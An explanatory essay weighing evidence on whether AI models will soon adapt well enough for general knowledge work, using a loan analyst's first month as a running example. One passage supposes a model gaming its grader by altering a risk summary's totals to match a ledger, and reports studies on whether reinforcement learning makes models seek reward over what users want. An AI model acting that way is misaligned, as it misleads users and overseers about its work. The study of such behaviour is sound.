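# Can AI models adapt well enough to do general knowledge work soon? The evidence for and against

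## What the question means: adaptability, transfer and knowledge work

Knowledge work is paid work that consists mainly of handling information, such as analysis, drafting, design, accounting or programming. Large language models are neural networks that companies train on very large amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions, use software tools and finish tasks. As of December 2026, the strongest models work for long stretches without help and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who accept this still disagree about whether such systems will soon do knowledge work in general. Much of the disagreement is about adaptability, meaning how well and how fast a system becomes competent at a task that nobody prepared it for.

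Employers seldom test people's adaptability directly. They look at a candidate's degree and experience, and assume that someone who has already learned some skills can learn a few more. That assumption needs to be justified for an AI model, and it helps to look first at what a job requires.

### A new analyst's first month

Suppose a firm that lends to mid-sized manufacturers hires an analyst. In her first week she builds a cash-flow forecast for a borrower. Nobody at the firm has to teach her how, because she already knows accounting, can use spreadsheets and writes reasonably well.

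In the second week her manager asks for a risk summary in the firm's own format. She reads three old summaries, drafts one and finds that her totals don't match the ledger. After an hour she works out that the firm books lease payments a quarter late. Her education didn't cover the format or the late booking, so she learned them by reading, guessing and checking.

By the fourth week she no longer struggles with the leases. She also knows that one regional office sends its figures with the signs reversed, and that the head of the credit committee reads only the first page. Her latest summary took an afternoon, down from three days for her first.

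Her performance depends on the skills she brought, what she can work out on the spot, and the lessons she keeps. A model has some counterpart to each, but these vary widely in quality.

### What a model has in their place

A model's closest equivalent to the analyst's education is stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the others. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and after each prediction a training program adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Later, in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel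 of the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes this stage as a way to produce data, in which the developer uses computing power to generate attempts until some are good, then trains the model on those. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so developers also pay human experts to write worked examples.

A task is in distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training material, and out of distribution if it doesn't. A cash-flow forecast is among the most in-distribution office tasks, while the lender's home-made risk format is out of distribution. For tasks between these two, outsiders mostly have to guess. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes this as an obstacle to testing how far models generalize, because nobody can be sure which tasks are unusual for a model without knowing what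 it saw in training.

Transfer is using ability gained on some tasks to do better on different ones, as when the analyst uses a habit from hunting for spreadsheet errors to trace the lease problem. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The analyst, who needed three old summaries, was far more sample-efficient than a learner who needed three thousand would be. A learner with plenty to transfer will usually need fewer fresh examples, but a system can transfer well without being sample-efficient, since it might need a huge amount of data to learn something once and then apply it widely.

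Developers freeze a model's weights when it goes into use, but the model can still pick up a task from its input alone, which is called in-context learning. If the lender pastes three old summaries into the input, the model may well produce a passable fourth. Patel (2025) describes seeing this effect while co-writing an essay with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but after Patel rewrote them and showed it the new versions, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good.

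When the session ends, the model loses that sense of Patel's style. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this problem for long projects in a passage that VentureBeat quoted: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An analyst with the same limitation would have to reread the three summaries every morning and find the lease problem again.

Continual learning means gaining skill from experience during use and keeping it for later work, which is how the analyst got from three days to an afternoon. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) likewise separates adjustment within a session, which leaves stored material unchanged, from change that lasts across many sessions. Developers have partial substitutes for lasting change. One is to let the model write notes to a file or database and feed them back into its input next time. Transformer's *Teaching AI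 to learn* compares such a model to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Another is to train the weights further on new material, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. To limit this, developers mix old material in with the new, or leave the main network unchanged and train a small set of extra weights on top. According to the Transformer article, the extra weights can amend what a model already knows but cannot turn it into an expert in a very different subject.

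Notes also lose information. A model's input has a maximum length, so on a long job the software may replace the working history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often reverse an optimization they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it. He compares teaching through written notes to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher then writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. The analogy fits a craft better than it fits the lender's office, where a sentence or two can convey much of what the analyst learned (late leases, reversed signs). The share of a job that is difficult to teach through notes probably matters a lot here, and it is hard to judge from outside the job.

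The software around a model, called its harness, controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. For example, a harness might include a script that gives the model the firm's old summaries each morning and saves its notes each evening. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Designers build harnesses around their guesses about what the model cannot do alone, and according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, these guesses become outdated as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its input, so engineers added resets to compensate. A poor result from an old harness may therefore understate a new model's ability, and a good result may partly reflect the engineers' work on the harness.

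### Why a high score leaves the matter open

Suppose the lender now tries a model on fifty old cases and judges forty-five of its summaries as good as the analyst's. The model may have been trained on thousands of similar documents, it may have inferred the format from samples in its input, or the harness may have supplied notes from earlier sessions in which the model got everything wrong. Any of these could produce the same score, but the lender would want to know which one did before changing the format.

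In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) uses chess to argue that skill at a task is not enough to show general ability. People have to learn chess, so a person who plays it well must have learning abilities that would be useful for many other tasks. A chess program doesn't need those abilities. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill at a chosen task, and the score will not show how little the system generalizes. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had.

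Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalization by how far new tasks differ from what a system has met before. Local generalization covers new examples of a known task, such as another borrower's application on the same form. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including ones the system's developers did not foresee. For the analyst, that family might be any credit question that reaches the firm. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with the old ones. A stricter version of the test requires the task to be new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise the system may succeed because they anticipated the task and prepared it.

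In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose measuring adaptability by how long a system takes to learn a new task and the range of tasks it can learn. They distinguish definitions of advanced AI that require a system to be able to perform tasks from those that require it to be able to learn them. They argue that testing the first kind requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas speed is an obvious measure of learning.

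There is direct evidence that models that do a task well can fail to adapt when its conditions change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The researchers found an assumption that a successful run had relied on, such as that a certain folder accepts new files, and made it false without telling the agent. They left the instructions and pass criteria unchanged, and kept an altered task only if the old solution now failed and another one worked. On one set of 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, GPT-5.4-mini passed 94.5 per cent of the originals and Kimi-2.6 passed 92.7 per cent. On the altered versions, GPT-5.4-mini passed only 61.9 per cent, while Kimi-2.6 passed 74.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.5, which had passed 97.0 per cent of the originals. When the researchers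 stated the change in the instructions, the models they tested recovered about 72 per cent of the loss on average, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what had gone wrong.

These are small, curated tasks with one change each, and the comparison is only among models. Human engineers would presumably also do somewhat worse on the altered tasks. Still, the result shows that the models' ranking on familiar tasks can reverse when the tasks are altered, so that ranking is an unreliable guide to how they handle changes.

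The same experiment makes the division into three sources less clear. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture that included tasks with hidden changes, and compared it with a copy trained on the same number of ordinary tasks. On altered tasks that neither had seen, the first model succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time and the copy 11.1 per cent, with almost no difference on ordinary tasks. So training can put some of the ability to work things out on the spot into the weights. A model that copes with the lender's odd format may do so because it trained on many odd formats, and it is not obvious whether that is adaptability or very broad preparation.

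Chollet grants that performance on a task is exactly the right measure if the task, as specified, is all anyone wants from a system, so some buyers need not care whether it can adapt.

### Strange intelligence

In people, strength in one area is a fair hint of strength in others, but the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that it is a mistake to assume the same of AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so any single scale from less to more intelligent will be somewhat arbitrary. AI systems also have a different architecture and history from humans, so their abilities should form a strange pattern, with superhuman results next to errors that few people would make.

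Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the example of image-recognition programs, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs never grasped the category. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and no one concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The argument applies to enthusiasts as well as sceptics, since an excellent IQ score doesn't show that a system can do office work any more than one bizarre failure shows that it is generally weak.

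Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. In the *Claudiness* analysis, a single general dimension accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Epoch AI offers two explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers pay to improve each of them. Epoch AI found a slight hint of the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern, on which Claude models stood out as good at acting through software and less good at vision and advanced mathematics.

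The correlations do not really refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because benchmark scores can be correlated across models even if every model has a profile of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. Benchmarks also cover only tasks that somebody thought worth testing, and developers often train for those same tasks. No benchmark includes the lender's risk format. Still, a high general score should give the lender some comfort if the world is deep, but rather little if it is contingent.

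### How adaptable now, and how fast is that changing

This debate often conflates how adaptable models are today with whether their adaptability is improving quickly enough for general knowledge work within the next few years. A model that learns badly now might learn well enough in three years, but rising scores might also reflect little improvement in learning. Even Patel, who calls the lack of continual learning a huge problem, expects models to learn on the job eventually. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that models fall short of people more in degree than in kind. He said they learn less from each experience and are worse at judging whether their own work went well, but are improving at both. If he is right, the main remaining disagreement is about how fast models will improve.

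Some people think broad transfer is near, because training on more and more varied tasks is already producing general problem-solving ability, and more such training will lead to learning on the job. Others think models get their ability from enormous quantities of data and human expertise and remain weak learners, so each new kind of task requires more of both. Still others think machines can do most office work without human-like learning, because developers can train them on the common tasks one after another. This last view depends on how much of a job like the analyst's resembles her first week and how much resembles her second, which, as Dwarkesh Podcast notes, is a question about jobs rather than AI research.

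## The case that broad transfer is near

People who expect broad transfer soon seldom set out the whole argument in one place. A laboratory launching a model will point to its scores, while a blogger answering a sceptic will talk about memory or training methods. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Larger models and more varied training have improved many abilities together.
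2. Learning a task from the input is itself a skill that models acquire in training, and it grows with scale.
3. Training across enough different tasks rewards general methods over tricks that work on only one.
4. The remaining gaps, such as memory, are engineering problems on which progress is steady.
5. So models should become broadly competent within a few years.

Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the conclusion. A model may improve at many things and learn quickly from examples, yet be years away from doing the work of the analyst's second week.

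### Many abilities improving together

The scores that laboratories publish with a new model are the usual evidence here. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 model, the company reports record results in fields as far apart as cybersecurity and office work. It credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Some of its figures, next to those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, look like this:

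| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Professional | AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Professional | Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Coding | DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Academic | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Science and health | LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |
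| Cybersecurity | SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% |

The gains are broad but uneven. The LifeSciBench score hardly rose, although it was forty points below the maximum. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor 60.9.

These gains support broad transfer only if they have a shared cause. If OpenAI used separate training material to produce each one, the lender could infer little from them about how the model will handle a home-made format. OpenAI attributes part of the improvement in office work to "targeted training for professional environments", which is what a sceptic would expect. Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks are consistent with either a shared cause or separate training.

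Tests that developers could not have prepared for are more informative. To answer concerns that old software flaws had appeared in models' training data, OpenAI built a test from flaws of the preceding three months. Sol scored 5.5 per cent on it and Astra 39.0 per cent, compared with 78.5 and 100 per cent on the older version. The large improvement from Sol to Astra therefore carried over to new material, but the older test overstated both models' ability, unless the new flaws are simply harder to exploit. Those who think broad transfer is near can also cite ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation credits Astra with learning more efficiently on it as well as scoring higher.

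### Learning from examples since GPT-3

Before 2020, preparing a language model for a new task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that a large enough model could often perform new tasks without this further training. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable predecessor. They gave it an instruction alone, with one example, or with as many examples as fitted into its input, typically 10 to 100, and did not change its weights.

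Their explanation begins with pretraining. A web page may contain a small repeated exercise, such as a list of words with their translations, and a model that picks up the pattern halfway down will predict the rest of the list better. Training a model to predict text therefore develops its ability to pick up patterns quickly. A user can later draw on that ability by giving the model a few examples of a task.

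If this is right, larger models should be better at learning from examples, so Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. When the models had to remove random symbols from a word, extra examples helped the large models much more than the small ones. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores with several examples also rose faster with size than scores with none, though the researchers warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. It struggled on some reading tests even with examples.

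"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognizing tasks it had learned in training. A model given ten English sentences with their French translations has already learned French, so the examples may only indicate that the task is translation. Recognizing a familiar task would not teach a model facts specific to one firm, such as that it books its leases late.

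*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) offers some evidence of learning beyond recognition. In its experiments, GPT-3 worked through a series of small problems in predicting numbers. Within a single problem, it matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. Its errors also fell from the first problem to the last, apparently because it began each new one with expectations closer to the truth. The learning was modest, since the relationships between the numbers were simple.

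To do office work, models would have to learn reliably without tidy examples. The analyst had to discover the lease problem herself, and in the tests by Singh and colleagues, models lost much of their accuracy when a condition changed without notice. Defenders reply that models are improving at this too. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that models trained to reason before answering had made in-context learning far more powerful, and he pointed to rapid progress on ARC-AGI. Plotting a learning curve like GPT-3's on an unfamiliar job for each generation of models would test the claim better than a single score.

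### Why varied training might produce general methods

Nobody had to add variety to GPT-3's training data, because text from the web was already varied. The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls web crawling a "Novelty Pump". Almost every new page contained something unfamiliar, even if only a new kind of typo, and this kept models from simply memorizing their training text.

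Developers now also create varied tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of training environments at about a million, where each environment is a task and the setting in which the model attempts it. On balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips, during which Beam attempted tasks more than 100 million times.

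*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, though it might still yield only a collection of separate tricks. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues that describes quantitatively the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. A trait here is a recurring pattern in how a model behaves or reasons.

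An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that on some task a model uses a general strategy with probability *p*, and otherwise falls back on habits that suit only that task. If the general strategy earns an average reward of *G* and the local habits earn *L*, the expected reward is

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose *G* is 0.6, *L* is 0.4, and the model uses the general strategy once in a hundred attempts. Its average reward is 0.402. Attempts that use the general strategy score higher than the rest, so training makes the strategy more common. But practice also improves the local habits, and if *L* catches up with *G* while *p* is still small, the general strategy loses its advantage and stays rare.

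Training on more tasks favors the general strategy over task-specific tricks. Whenever the general strategy succeeds on one task, the model becomes more likely to use it on the others, whereas a trick that works on one task doesn't help elsewhere. If the total number of attempts is fixed, adding tasks also leaves fewer attempts to learn each task's tricks. With 100,000 attempts, the model gets 10,000 tries at each of ten tasks, but only ten tries at each of ten thousand. In the toy model, the rarer the general strategy is at the start, the more tasks are needed before it becomes more common than the tricks.

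This works only if the general strategy carries over from task to task, which *Physics of RL* assumes. The model must also try the strategy occasionally, since training cannot strengthen something that never occurs. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and presents the link with variety as a hypothesis.

The example both works use, reward-seeking, also poses a difficulty. A reward-seeking model works out how its attempt will be scored and acts on that. This strategy is useful wherever there is a grader, but it isn't competence. At the lender's office, the model might make the totals in a risk summary match the ledger simply by altering them. One reader of *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also works across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, and someone replied that most abstract reasoning skills are probably like this. Varied training may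 well favour both sound methods and pleasing the grader, and the theory does not determine the proportions.

Experiments on whether training teaches models to please their graders have had mixed results so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

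To test whether the premise holds for competence, researchers would train models with the same computing power on different numbers of environments, then try them on jobs unlike any of those environments. Singh and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they gave a model practice on hidden changes, but they tested it on tasks of the same general kind. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found wider transfer, but of traits rather than competence. When they used reinforcement learning to instil traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in fields including health and education, the traits also appeared in other fields. A model trained this way could become more honest about its bookkeeping without becoming better at bookkeeping.

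Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws the opposite conclusion from the amount of this training. He argues that if models were close to learning as people do, training them in one skill after another would be pointless. A detail in Lambert's lecture gives his argument some support. Several developers now train a specialist model for each field and then use the specialists to teach a single final model, which seems roundabout if broad training already produces general ability. But they may do this only because it is convenient for separate teams to work on separate specialists.

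Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who answered an earlier Patel essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that people also need a great deal of training. An American doctor completes a degree, then four years of medical school and four of residency, and many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years. Hardly anyone has invested that much in teaching a model one job. This is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't address how much a person or a model learns from the same amount of teaching.

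### Memory as an engineering problem

Mowshowitz accepts that nobody has solved continual learning, but thinks users can already work around many of the gaps. Patel had complained that a model lost its sense of his style when a session ended, so Mowshowitz suggests starting each session with a selection of Patel's earlier rewrites. If a programming agent keeps reversing an optimization, the programmer can explain it in a comment beside the code, where the agent will see it. He adds that, unlike the teacher in Patel's saxophone analogy, a user can bring back the same model in the same state as often as necessary.

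Interconnects makes the argument more generally, calling continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert doubts anyone has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. By one model's estimate, the newsletter's whole archive was only about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which some models could take as input even in 2025. He expects larger inputs, better retrieval and more computing power to produce systems that look indistinguishable from continual learners, even though they work differently from people.

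Some of this has since arrived. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose why a fix failed. In Codex, its programming tool, Astra can now keep notes instead of repeatedly compressing its history into one summary, and it can search that history for anything the notes missed. On a test of finding items in inputs of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 per cent and its predecessor 73.8.

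Finding a note is probably easier than learning from experience, as the analyst did. She also got faster with practice, and after the lease problem she would know to question a similar item in another ledger. To show that engineering is closing this gap, someone would have to follow a model through weeks of the same job, with ordinary corrections from colleagues, and see whether it improved as she did.

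*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* rejects the engineering view. It lists continual learning, data efficiency, generalization and reliability among the problems that need fundamental research, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That last claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's learning curves or Astra's results on new software flaws. But they don't rule out the narrower claim that something basic is still missing.

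Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discuss a more specific version of it, which they attribute to the researcher Steven Byrnes. In this version, a system that starts by imitating text cannot become a true continual learner through later reinforcement learning, and would need a different kind of training from the start. One reader answers that the obstacle is mostly economic. Each company would have to teach its own copy of the model and start over at the next upgrade, so developers who release a new model every couple of months have little reason to build one that learns continually.

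The discussion follows "New Paradigms Won't Save You", an essay by the blog's author, Scott Alexander, aimed at people who are reassured by the thought that advanced AI needs a new method. As one reader restates the argument, laboratories are content to keep scaling for now, but if scaling stopped working, they could all switch to research at once and would find a new method if one exists. Another reader thinks competing companies are already working hard on every available approach, but agrees with Alexander that they won't commit fully to the search until scaling stalls. A switch to research would add less if much of that work is already under way.

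### Getting from there to "a few years"

The arguments about memory support a near date in different ways. Lambert extends a trend in context and computing power, and in 2025 he expected the result to feel like rapid adaptation by 2027. Alexander's argument relies on a discovery, so there is no trend to extend.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks models may lack continual learning only until someone finds the right trick, as happened when developers applied reinforcement learning to models' written reasoning. Patel takes the same episode as a warning, because the idea looks simple in hindsight but two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mowshowitz estimates that putting the idea fully into practice took about four months once people knew it worked. He expects laboratories to find the next such idea more easily because they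 have more money and can use reasoning models to help.

In a reply to Patel that Mowshowitz quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that models will speed up AI research once they surpass human programmers. A form of lasting learning that seems due in 2032 would then arrive within months. *AI 2027* describes a crude first version, in which developers add a round of training every week, and later every day, on new material that includes records of actual work. At the lender's, such a model might train each night on the analyst's corrections, and its developers would have to make sure that new training did not erase what it had already learned.

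## The case that models borrow their ability from data and people

Sceptics can accept every score in OpenAI's table and still doubt that broad transfer is near. They think the models' ability comes mostly from work that people did in advance, and that a model will struggle wherever people haven't done that work.

Models could borrow ability from people during training, through the text people have written and the examples experts write for particular skills. They could also borrow it during use, when somebody chooses the task, words the prompt, builds the harness and checks the result. Either could happen without the other, since a model that learned everything from text might run a project alone, while one that learned by trial and error might still need someone to tell it what to do next.

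If a model mastered a subject that its developers had kept out of its training data, it would be hard to say that it borrowed the skill in training. To test whether a model borrows ability from people during use, the lender could give it access to the ledger and the inbox for a month without assigning it any tasks. If it wrote the right summaries anyway, that would count against this kind of borrowing.

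### What developers buy from experts

Patel makes the most concrete case that models borrow their ability in training, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, companies that recruit professionals to produce training data. Some are for Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files. Others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, or management consultants to write template market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year from this work, and he expects it to earn tens of billions soon.

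In reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel asks readers to imagine needing a couple of decades of courses, with hundreds of professors, to learn how to polish a Word file.

Patel points out that a model that has already read much of the internet still needs many experts to teach it a new skill, whereas an educated adult can pick up another programming language without a hundred teachers. One could explain the total amount of data a model needs by saying that it starts from nothing and has a whole education to catch up on. Patel's argument is better because it concerns the next skill, which is what an employer cares about.

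Still, the listings show only what developers buy, not how badly a model would do without it. A company might pay three hundred lawyers for a modest improvement on work that its customers value, even if the model could already do a passable job. To measure how much the examples help, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the lawyers' examples and one without, and compare them.

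Patel also argues that data must be driving most of the progress because competitors catch up so fast. Epoch AI had reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can train on outputs collected through a leading model's public interface, but it can't copy the leader's training tricks that way.

Companies that train on a leading model's outputs can catch up quickly, which shows that ability is easy to pass on as data. It is weaker evidence of how the leader got that ability, because the outputs reflect everything the leader learned, whether from experts, from reinforcement learning or through a better method. Byrnes (2026) notes in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that companies train on a better model's outputs whenever they can, but cannot advance the state of the art by doing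 so.

A reader of Byrnes's post guesses that laboratories have directly or indirectly employed roughly 100,000 people at the level of graduate students to give training feedback. In one technique the reader describes, an expert gives a model hints until it solves a problem. Developers then delete the hints and train on what remains, which looks like unaided reasoning. In another version, the model writes the hints itself after a long attempt, so people contribute much less. Outsiders would have trouble telling which method produced a given skill.

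### How much reinforcement learning adds

If models mainly imitate, reinforcement learning should change them only a little, and Byrnes argues that this is the case. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every word, whereas in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards it may get a single grade for thousands of words. He estimates that even if this training used half of a developer's computing power, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information the model takes in.

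He accepts that the small change makes models much better at things companies care about, which is why companies pay for it. One of his readers thinks that counting information this way understates what reinforcement learning adds. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for and knowing how to reason both take information, but knowing how to reason is much more valuable. A working reinforcement learning program fits into about 500 lines of code, so a general skill might not take much information either.

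Byrnes imagines a problem that needs twenty correct steps in a row. Before reinforcement learning, the model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, so its chance of solving the problem is one in a hundred billion billion. If training raises the chance per step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem about 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes says it would be unreasonable to call this a new way of solving the problem, since the model could already get each step right some of the time. That seems right about the mechanism, but training has still made a useless model useful to an employer, without anyone writing out the twenty steps for it.

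Findings are mixed on whether reinforcement learning does more than this. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that long training with a method called ProRL could produce solutions entirely absent from the original model. Byrnes doubts that they ruled out the twenty-step explanation. According to a reader of his post, another paper found that if the original model gets many tries at a problem, its best answer usually beats the trained model's. Byrnes warns that the research he relies on is old by the standards of the field and did not use the strongest models.

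Byrnes would change his mind if he saw something like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and go. In 72-hour runs, it surpassed centuries of human ideas about those games. Byrnes says many people talk as if reinforcement learning will do the same for language models in any subject with checkable answers, even one far from anything humans have thought about. He calls this an undecided hypothesis, and in July 2026 he could not recall a demonstration of it.

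### Imitation and innovation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues made a broader version of the argument in a 2023 paper, which Mensa reposted as *Kids outsmart leading artificial intelligence models in a simple creativity test*. They argue that a language model is better seen as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, which lets people use what others have already worked out. They object to treating it as an individual whose intelligence can be ranked. A culture needs both imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They expected models to be much better at imitation than at innovation.

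The researchers tested this with everyday objects. In one problem, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot will work. In a separate imitation task, participants chose which object went best with a compass, and the correct answer was the ruler. The researchers gave each model every problem six times, once for each order of the three objects, because the order affected its answers.

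| Who answered | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

On innovation, text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, scored far below the roughly 33 per cent expected from random guessing. It evidently tended to pick the familiar partner. GPT-4 mostly avoided this error, although small children still scored higher.

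These scores are out of date, and they are weak evidence of a permanent limit because they rose from 8.9 to 75.9 per cent between two OpenAI models. Running the same problems on current models would also show little. The examples have been public for years and may be in the training data, so a new test would need new problems.

Changes in training have also dated the theory. Gopnik and her colleagues said that nothing in the training of large language models was designed for finding out what is true, and contrasted them with reinforcement learning systems, which act on the world and change in response. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively to train language models. A model that runs a program, sees it fail and tries again is getting feedback from something other than human text, though a test suite exposes it to much less of the world than a child encounters in a kitchen.

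### Stored skill and quick learning

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and practised skill that someone has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through problems where that knowledge and skill are little help. The analyst's knowledge of accounting was crystallized, but she needed fluid intelligence to find the late lease payments. Many sceptics think models have a huge amount of crystallized intelligence and rather little fluid intelligence, though their argument doesn't require that models have none.

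It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it is adapting or relying on practice, since a model trained on enough unusual cases, like the one Singh and colleagues trained, may seem adaptable in most office work.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly, and that a large collection of skills learned slowly is no substitute. The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional player has played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35. That is about 23 years of play, so the human still learned more than 2,500 times faster.

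AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training ended, but its opponents kept learning. Some top players suspected its results levelled off because the few hundred people of similar skill kept meeting it and worked out how to beat it. Bouchard thinks a short match favours such a program, but a hundred games over a month would favour the human. This evidence is anecdotal, but the lender faces a similar problem because borrowers and regulators change their behaviour.

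Bouchard also argues that the data needed to learn many skills scarcely exist, and this applies directly to knowledge work. Therapy sessions are private, and so are most business negotiations. A learner that needs thousands of examples can't become good at a skill for which only a few dozen records exist.

Part of Bouchard's case is out of date. Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, but models have since produced new results in mathematics. The comparison with AlphaStar is also weak, because a language model starts a new task with far more relevant knowledge than AlphaStar had.

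Ilya Sutskever, who has built frontier models and left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, reaches a milder conclusion. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble an extreme version of the first.

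He used this to explain why models did so well on tests while their economic effect lagged. Developers have to choose what to use in reinforcement learning, and he suspects they take inspiration from the tests they want a new model to do well on. If the model then generalizes poorly, it will do much better on those tests than in actual work.

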